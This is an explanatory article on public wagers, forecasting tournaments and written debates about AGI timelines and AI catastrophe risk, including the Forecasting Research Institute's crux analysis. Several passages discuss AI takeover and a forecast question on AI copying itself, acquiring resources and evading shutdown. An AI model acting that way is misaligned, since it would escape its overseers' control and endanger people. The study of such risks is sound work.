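In one of the oldest well-known wagers on AI, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. Three judges must each interview a computer and three people by text, for two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of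 the people.

These rules leave much less to interpretation than Metaculus's question did, but they too measure general ability imperfectly. A very capable system could fail because its developers had trained it to say that it is an AI. If Kurzweil wins, he will have correctly predicted that AI would have a specific ability by a specific date, but people will still disagree about how much that ability matters.

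Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tried to cover a wider range of abilities. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, with a panel of judges to decide which of them AI could do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications;
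- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help;
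- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so AI must manage at least one of the three prize-level tasks even if it can do all the others. Those three are also among the hardest to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, but this panel must decide soon after the end of 2027. One good demonstration would not be enough for the more ordinary tasks, because the panel also has to decide what counts as "reliably" writing code or learning "almost any" game.

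Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses if it succeeds. Someone who cared only about the expected amount would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000/22,000). The same person would take Marcus's side even if they thought AI had only a 10% chance of falling short, so Marcus's acceptance is very weak evidence of his forecast. Brundage may have accepted poor odds because the money goes to charity.

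The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against *AI 2027* soon after publishing it. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accepted, betting that the scenario would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo had predicted developments in AI year by year. If, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* has been at least as accurate as the earlier post, Kulveit pays $800; otherwise he receives $100. Some combination of Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI models of the day will decide the outcome.

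At those odds, the bet is worth making for the project if it has a better than one-in-nine chance of winning, while Kulveit needs to be at least 89% confident. In its announcement, the project called the odds "criminal" and joked that the team was giving Kulveit money. Suppose Kokotajlo thought the new scenario had a 20% chance of matching the old post, and Kulveit thought 5%. A win for Kulveit would then favour his view by only 1.2 to 1 (0.95/0.80), because both had expected it. A win for the project would favour Kokotajlo's view by 4 to 1 (0.20/0.05).

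The bet also compares two of Kokotajlo's forecasts, his 2021 post and *AI 2027*, and does not directly test when AGI will arrive. The judges must decide how to weigh a precise prediction that missed by a few months against a vague one that came true. *AI 2027* might lose because it covers a period that is harder to predict, or because the 2021 post was unusually good.

The project's bet with Diego Basch is closer to a timeline forecast. Basch will receive $100 if AI has not reached the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and will pay $100 if it has. Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will judge. The equal stakes suggest that one side put the probability of reaching the milestone by then above 50% and the other put it below, but they don't show how far apart the two estimates were.

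### Why it is hard to bet on AGI

Someone who expects AGI soon may see little to gain from winning a bet on it. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect. If it makes goods and services extremely cheap, an extra $1,000 may hardly matter.

Suppose A gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and B gives it 5%. If money kept its value, A would accept anything better than even odds and B would offer up to 19 to 1, so they could agree on a bet. Now suppose A expects a dollar after AGI to be worth a fraction *v* of a dollar today. For each dollar risked, A must win at least (1 − *p*)/(*pv*) dollars, where *p* is A's probability of AGI. With *p* at 0.5 and *v* at one tenth, A needs odds of 10 to 1, which B would still offer. With *v* at one fiftieth, A needs 50 to 1, which is more than B would offer, so they can't bet even though they disagree as much as before.

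If B also expected money to lose its value, B could promise A a much larger sum, since paying it would hurt less. But A would then have to trust B to pay a large debt in a changed world. Putting the whole sum in escrow would make payment more certain, but B could not use the money in the meantime.

A long wait also makes a bet less attractive to both sides. At 5% interest a year, $10,000 would grow to about $37,000 over the 27 years of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, so someone who locked up that stake without interest would give up about $27,000. People can avoid that loss by betting small sums, as Basch did, but $100 gives a well-known forecaster little reason to change a forecast, and public embarrassment probably matters more.

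Additional bets may provide little new evidence if they all depend on the same event. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the wagers people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028. That could decide all of ten bets on whether AI will replace programmers, transform science or double a company's revenue. If the absence of an explosion favoured the sceptics' view by 1.9 to 1, the evidence from sceptics winning all ten bets would still favour it by little more than 1.9 to 1.

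The project therefore asked for conditional bets, such as predictions of what would happen if an intelligence explosion occurred. These bets would be void if none did. They can reveal disagreements about the consequences of an intelligence explosion between people who agree on its date. But they pay out only after an intelligence explosion, when the money may be worth least.

People can partly avoid the wait for AGI by predicting nearer events, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did with AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI Futures Project offered bounties for corrections to its scenario, which it could pay before AGI arrived. Neither method directly establishes when AGI will arrive.

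### Paying the believer first

A loan can solve the problem of worthless winnings. The sceptic lends money now to the person who expects AGI, who repays a larger sum later only if AGI has not arrived. The borrower can then spend the money while it is still useful.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a similar arrangement in 2017. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or indifferent AI had not ended the world by January 2030. In that case, Yudkowsky will have paid about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. Caplan's claim does not depend on when AGI arrives, since he will win if it comes in 2028 and leaves the world intact.

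The same method could test a timeline forecast. In the earlier case, A gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, and B gives it 15%. B could pay A $1,000 at the end of 2026. At the end of 2032, A would repay $2,000 unless AGI had arrived. A expects to repay $300 on average (0.15 × $2,000). B expects to receive $1,700 on average, a return of about 9% a year, so both have reason to accept.

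But A might get a better deal from a bank. At 8% interest, A would owe about $1,590 after six years whether or not AGI had arrived. If AGI had made money worthless by then, A would not mind repaying the bank. With a 15% chance that AGI had not arrived, the loan would cost A an average of about $240 in money that still mattered, compared with $300 for the bet. If A expected money to keep its value even after AGI, the bet would cost much less than the loan, but A could make an ordinary wager instead.

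A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He accepted that banks might offer better terms than his bet, but argued that a borrower should take bank loans until another loan was no longer worthwhile, and then take the bet as well. He acknowledged that the bet would not suit people who were certain AGI would soon bring doom or utopia, though he considered that view extreme.

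B also risks not being repaid. A has little reason to save for a debt that A expects never to fall due, and may have nothing left if AGI does not arrive. An escrow account would protect B but defeat the purpose of the loan, which was to let A spend the money. They would also still need to define AGI and find someone to rule on whether it had arrived, since A, with $2,000 at stake, would have a strong reason to say that it had.

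## Tournaments and long collaborations between people who disagree about AI

A wager can show who was right about one event, but it doesn't require the two sides to explain their views to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two exercises in which participants had to do so. In 2022 it rewarded forecasters for persuading one another about threats to humanity, and in 2023 it had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend eight weeks debating it. Both exercises dealt mainly with the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they also included questions about AI timelines.

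### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up its timeline forecasts with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They deliberated in teams over four stages, and each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The institute designed the rewards to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These are better aims than winning a vote, although nobody can yet check whether an argument about 2100 improved anyone's accuracy.

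The tournament had two questions about AGI: when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and when there would be "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass four tests. The tests resembled those in Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI", but had questions across many fields and job-interview-style programming problems instead of language puzzles and college-entrance mathematics.

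| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |

The medians for advanced AI are 14 years apart, but each group's range covers about 70 years or more. The samples were also small. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI.

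One team traced its members' disagreement to the evidence they started from. Those with short timelines were extrapolating from impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others were thinking of about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. Several teams also cited other people's forecasts, including Metaculus's, which had recently shortened by years. One team suggested in its summary that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for longer. Deferring may be sensible for an individual, but it makes members of a group more likely to make the same errors.

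A survey after the tournament showed how much a label can affect forecasts. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% to "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. When the question described the same growth without the label, they gave it a median chance of 3% by 2100. A later deadline cannot make an event less likely. The experts made the same mistake, with medians of 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, as the equal numbers of answers suggest, some of them contradicted themselves. Two debaters could contradict themselves in the same way, and an audience would be unlikely to notice.

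### How little the groups converged

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about most of the threats in the tournament, and most of all about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although they worked together and had a reason to share persuasive arguments. They often agreed about near-term developments but still disagreed about extinction.

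Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this agreement about the near future with forecasts of the year an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters predicted 2035 and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so the experts were closer, but their date was still five years too late. A listener might reasonably trust the superforecasters' dates for AI a little less. But one mathematics competition is weak evidence about AGI, and the experts no longer had the shorter timelines in the institute's 2026 survey, which used a different definition of AGI. The superforecasters' median in that survey was three years earlier than the experts'.

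### Eight weeks with 22 people

Some readers thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and could not absorb it in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI.

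In April and May 2023, before these two comments appeared in July, the institute ran a second exercise with fewer people and much more time. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

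Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants, who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk, made a first forecast and then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, and a moderator steered most of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

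| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001%–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4%–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

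Five sceptics raised their forecasts because their views changed and four lowered theirs, so the group did not move in any clear direction. Its median forecast rose slightly, but its mean fell. There was no comparison group that made forecasts without arguing, so the exact effect of the discussion is unknown. The participants' own explanations suggest it was very small.

The institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, and many of them had thought about the subject for years. The result therefore suggests that two prominent forecasters are unlikely to converge in a two-hour public debate. It is much weaker evidence about undecided listeners, since none took part.

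### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The groups might have failed to engage with or understand each other, they might expect different events by 2030, they might expect different things in the longer run, or they might disagree about more than AI.

To test the first explanation, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave mostly the same answers. Both said that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both said that concerned participants see rapid progress, an unsolved technical problem in controlling AI, and companies with incentives to be careless. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

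Neither group fully described the other's main arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The main points that concerned participants attributed to the sceptics did not include the sceptics' argument about timelines, that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction, although a few individuals mentioned delays in putting AI to use.

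Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because someone can repeat an opponent's argument accurately without seeing why the opponent finds it convincing, and the researchers accept that a deeper understanding might take longer. But the results make it hard to attribute the gap to simple ignorance of the other side's case.

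### The same technology and very different dates

The groups gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive this century. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance of its arrival by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

The two groups disagreed widely about what would follow. The institute asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

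Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Many important tasks might be among the small share that only humans can do, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and AI would need robots to gain power over physical resources. Companies or governments might build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

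These people would have disagreed very little in a debate on whether AGI will arrive this century, but their forecasts of when AI will take over from humans were 405 years apart. They could still disagree about how early in the century AGI will arrive, since a person whose median is 2035 and another whose median is 2075 could both give 90% by 2100. The published figures do not include a median date for powerful AI.

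The same pattern appeared in forecasts of harm. The institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in life satisfaction.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

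Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The groups nearly agree about the thousand years as a whole, which means much of their dispute about AI risk is about timing. This near-agreement is the strongest evidence in the project for any of the four explanations. But forecasts for the year 3023 express little more than attitudes, and many participants reported low confidence in their long-range numbers.

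The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median sceptic gave 2%, and the sceptics' highest forecast (11.2%) was below the concerned group's lowest (15%). People within each group disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely because it would show that people had kept very capable AI under control, and four thought it would make no difference.

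### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. Concerned participants tended to start from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on their continents. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

One concerned participant described the difference as a choice of default. A sceptic lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned person does the same with the things that must all go right for it to survive. If extinction needs five steps with a 40% chance each, the risk is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If survival needs three steps with a 90% chance each, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a risk of 27%. None of these inputs looks extreme, but the results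 are nearly as far apart as the two groups were. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, an assumption that caused much trouble in the debate about COVID-19.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to judge the concerned group's style of argument. One thought it might be special pleading unless the group's members also trusted long chains of reasoning on other subjects. Another answered that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the past record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is not good enough.

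The third reader's point would be stronger if the sceptics had a good record on AI. Most of them were superforecasters, and the typical superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than it did.

### Measuring a crux

The remaining explanation was that the groups expected different events by 2030. If so, their views would soon converge as they saw what happened. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 forecasting questions and about an hour on each of four more, some of them repeats. For each question they gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of an AI catastrophe if it did.

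Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by two measures. The value of information is the amount one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux. Call the crux C and the main question U. A forecaster who says *q* and then moves to *p* has changed by

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

with logarithms to base 10. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the improvement in a logarithmic accuracy score that the forecaster would expect from using *p* instead of *q*, if *p* is right. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

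VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U)).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her chance of catastrophe would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it does not. The first change has a value of 0.00797 and the second 0.00266, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.217. The crux provides about 2% of that maximum, which made it a good question by the project's standards.

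The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. The starting medians for catastrophe were 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
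| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may have assumed that anything that convinced people whose judgement they trust would convince them too, though they probably did not mean that they would copy their peers. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if the safety researchers changed their minds. An audience that trusts only one of two debaters might likewise learn nothing from a concession by the other.

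Several subjects that often come up in arguments about AI had no value for judging the risk of catastrophe, for the median person in either group. These included faster US growth, government testing of AI systems before release, and AI that writes successful apps and academic review articles. The finding may not hold for timelines. Someone who thinks AI could transform the economy without endangering anyone should learn much more from a jump in growth about timelines than about risk.

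### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a crux. For probabilities *p* and *q*, their disagreement is KL(*p*, *q*) + KL(*q*, *p*), which simplifies to (*p* − *q*) times the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. The measure is their current disagreement minus the weighted average of their disagreements after each possible answer. Rosenberg and colleagues set the weights by combining the two people's probabilities for the crux, using the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means the answer should increase their disagreement.

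Counting both versions, the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
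| Catastrophe, if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | | |

Their combined probability for the finding is 22.2%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is just over 5% less than 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and concluded that resolving the crux would narrow it by about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

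If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. In the more likely case that METR found nothing, they would disagree less, because Yael would become less worried while Blake's view would hardly change in either case.

The arithmetic also shows why strong cruxes are so hard to find. Yael's two possible forecasts average out to the present one (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9), as they must for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. Yael's expected forecast falls only because the calculation uses a 22.2% chance of the finding instead of Yael's 31.5%. If Blake and Yael had agreed about that chance, the expected gap in points would not have shrunk. A crux brings two people together on average when they disagree about whether it will happen, or when one answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

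The same mechanism can widen a disagreement. The question about the five safety researchers would increase disagreement by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned member of that pair gave this good news a 20% chance, and the sceptic gave it 1%. If it doesn't happen, which is likely given their combined probability, the concerned person becomes more worried and the sceptic's view doesn't change.

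### Whether better questions exist

Rosenberg and colleagues say one possible reason for the weak results is that the project failed to find the right questions, and they invite readers to propose better cruxes. But they add that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed, they would already disagree less.

That reply is logically unconvincing, as one of their own invented examples shows. Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. They agree that it is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it does not, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the transformation happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement, but nothing about the question would have made them agree sooner. The reply has better support in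 practice, since twenty-two well-informed people searched for two months, with help, and found no question that came close to this one.

There were other reasons to expect small effects. The years before 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100, and a sceptic who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Both obstacles would be smaller in a dispute over whether AGI will arrive by 2035, because the deadline is closer and both sides might start from less extreme probabilities.

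The estimates also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and those predictions were unreliable. One question concerned two disasters caused by AI within a few years, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After an hour on the same question, their median was 17%, below their starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of the attention policymakers were paying to AI.

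Sceptics may also be underestimating how much they would learn. Using the concerned group's probability for the METR finding instead of the sceptics' own would make the question's median value to a sceptic about 120 times as large. That value would still be small, but the question would rise from eighth to second among those most informative to sceptics. The institute also did not ask how anyone would react if several of the events happened together. A sceptic who could dismiss the METR finding alone might not dismiss it if the computing power that AI needs fell a hundredfold in the same year.

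## Timeline debates in which the forecasters gave numbers

Participants in those two exercises mostly forecast events decades away, so nobody can score their forecasts yet. Four public exchanges between 2021 and 2026 produced shorter-term forecasts, and events have settled a few of them. Ege Erdil, a researcher with long timelines, took part in three of the four. Kokotajlo took part in two, and has separately debated the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Erdil and Kokotajlo kept returning to the subject, so their answers also show how two opposed forecasters changed their minds over three years and what reasons they gave.

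### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued for gradual change, in which AI has large effects on the economy well before any system is powerful enough to take over. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who defended it in 2008. Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay line by line, then argued about it with him in a long text chat in September 2021.

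Yudkowsky thought that technology already advances in jumps, and Christiano thought that it mostly doesn't. These views should have led them to expect different things in the next few years, and Christiano offered to bet on almost anything Yudkowsky chose. But they had great trouble finding a question to bet on. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later summary, describes participants who talked past each other and struggled to find cruxes or predictions that would test their views. The search also made the debate less useful to readers. One of them noticed that Yudkowsky had made many arguments and Christiano almost none, because Christiano had spent the conversation describing his beliefs in order to find a bet.

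Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano first put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he raised this to 8%, and he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records both of these figures. Yudkowsky gave gold a chance of at least 16% and said he would need to look into it before going higher.

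Even this question was not fully defined. The obvious definition came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest whose rules required AI developers to release their system as open source before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky objected that practical obstacles like this could make a prediction false even when the ability existed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano therefore recorded the forecasts as below 8% and above 16% for an AI built before the Olympiad. He later had to clarify that the deadline was the Olympiad and not the end of 2025, five months later.

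### What the gold medal was worth

In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the company followed the human contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. The open-source rule would have excluded this model, so Yudkowsky's objection was a good one.

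Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is also a factor of two. A listener who had trusted them equally should afterwards have assigned a two-thirds probability to Yudkowsky having the better view. Without a medal, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. A reader who worked through the terms as a wager in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* got nearly the same figure.

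Neither man expected the outcome. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Another reader had suggested replacing the question with one about an outcome Yudkowsky thought well over 50% likely, perhaps a lower medal or a percentile. A third replied that there might be no such question, because someone can give a huge advance a 16% chance without giving a moderate one more than 50%.

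The medal is even weaker evidence about the original dispute. It came sooner than Christiano expected, but progress can be both fast and steady, and some observers expected this advance months ahead. The medal has a clearer bearing on dates, because Christiano had already said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds.

### Three forecasters and one question

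In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, invited three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines to debate in writing for three hours. He asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, their median answers are 4 years for Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, 13 for Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and 40 for Erdil, who was then at the research group Epoch. The question was about what AI could do, so slow adoption by employers would not delay the date.

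Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil distrusted any argument for such an extreme change, however convincing it sounded, because he could imagine an equally convincing one against it. Kokotajlo thought models and debates were better guides than a sense that a conclusion was wild. They could not see how to resolve this disagreement and spent most of the debate discussing remote jobs.

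Cotra and Kokotajlo both used a model that reduces the problem to two questions: how much computation it takes to train an AGI, and when companies will be able to supply that much. In this model, better algorithms reduce the amount required. Both pictured the first AGI as an agent built from a language model with a good deal of tinkering.

Their nine-year gap came from several moderate disagreements about how much tinkering and computation this would take. Cotra pointed out that models were much worse than people at learning new things from a few examples, and that they behaved erratically when given unusual inputs. She compared this with self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five or ten years earlier except in rare situations, and which then needed years of further work. Kokotajlo answered that a large group of AI agents could make errors as long as it could notice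 them and recover. Cotra agreed, but doubted that all of this would work within four years.

They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable did not allow enough for it. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies to plans, because people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, and that nobody halves the slope of a well-established trend to allow for it. He had already doubled his most optimistic guess, from two years to four, and did not think the law could justify adding another fifteen years.

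In 2023 companies could still increase training quickly by buying more of the chips already on sale, but within a few years they would need new chip factories, and progress would slow. A small disagreement could therefore put two forecasters' dates far apart, if one expected AGI before the slowdown and the other expected it to just miss that point. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote jobs would arrive within three or four years, before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

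Cotra said it was hard to argue about the difference between 25% and 50%, because a single piece of evidence that only one of them had noticed could explain it. Moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, which is only a little stronger than the Olympiad result. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed qualitatively about the technology and disagreed only about the numbers, and Cotra thought this was basically right.

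### Why Erdil's date was so much later

Erdil said that if he fully accepted the computation model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured most of what mattered. If the model had missed something important, he saw no other clear route to AGI and would expect the long delays that are normal for a technology nobody has a plan to build.

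The 50% weight that Erdil put on Cotra's model accounts for nearly all of the gap between their medians. If Cotra's forecast gave AGI an 80% chance within 40 years, that half of Erdil's probability would contribute 40 percentage points. The other half would need to add only 10 more to reach 50%, his median, which means a 20% chance of AGI within 40 years if the model is wrong. Such a low chance is consistent with his long tail, since he gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

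Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years and not 3 or 300. Erdil replied that his median was hard to justify, because he was giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition. His reply therefore contained little reasoning for an opponent to dispute.

Erdil described the world he expected within ten years. Companies would have increased training until they ran short of chips, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year. AI would have reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad after about five years. It would be valuable, like the rest of the technology industry, but it would still fail in strange ways and could not replace people throughout the economy.

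The most promising crux was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. Cotra's example was that brains that evolved to hunt antelope can also run companies. Erdil said he would move substantially towards the others if, by 2025, an AI trained on platform games and visual novels could play a first-person shooter decently after an hour's practice. Cotra would also have shortened her forecast, towards Kokotajlo's. But she was inclined not to expect such transfer and did not think it necessary, because companies could train AI directly to do AI research, and that AI would then speed up everything else.

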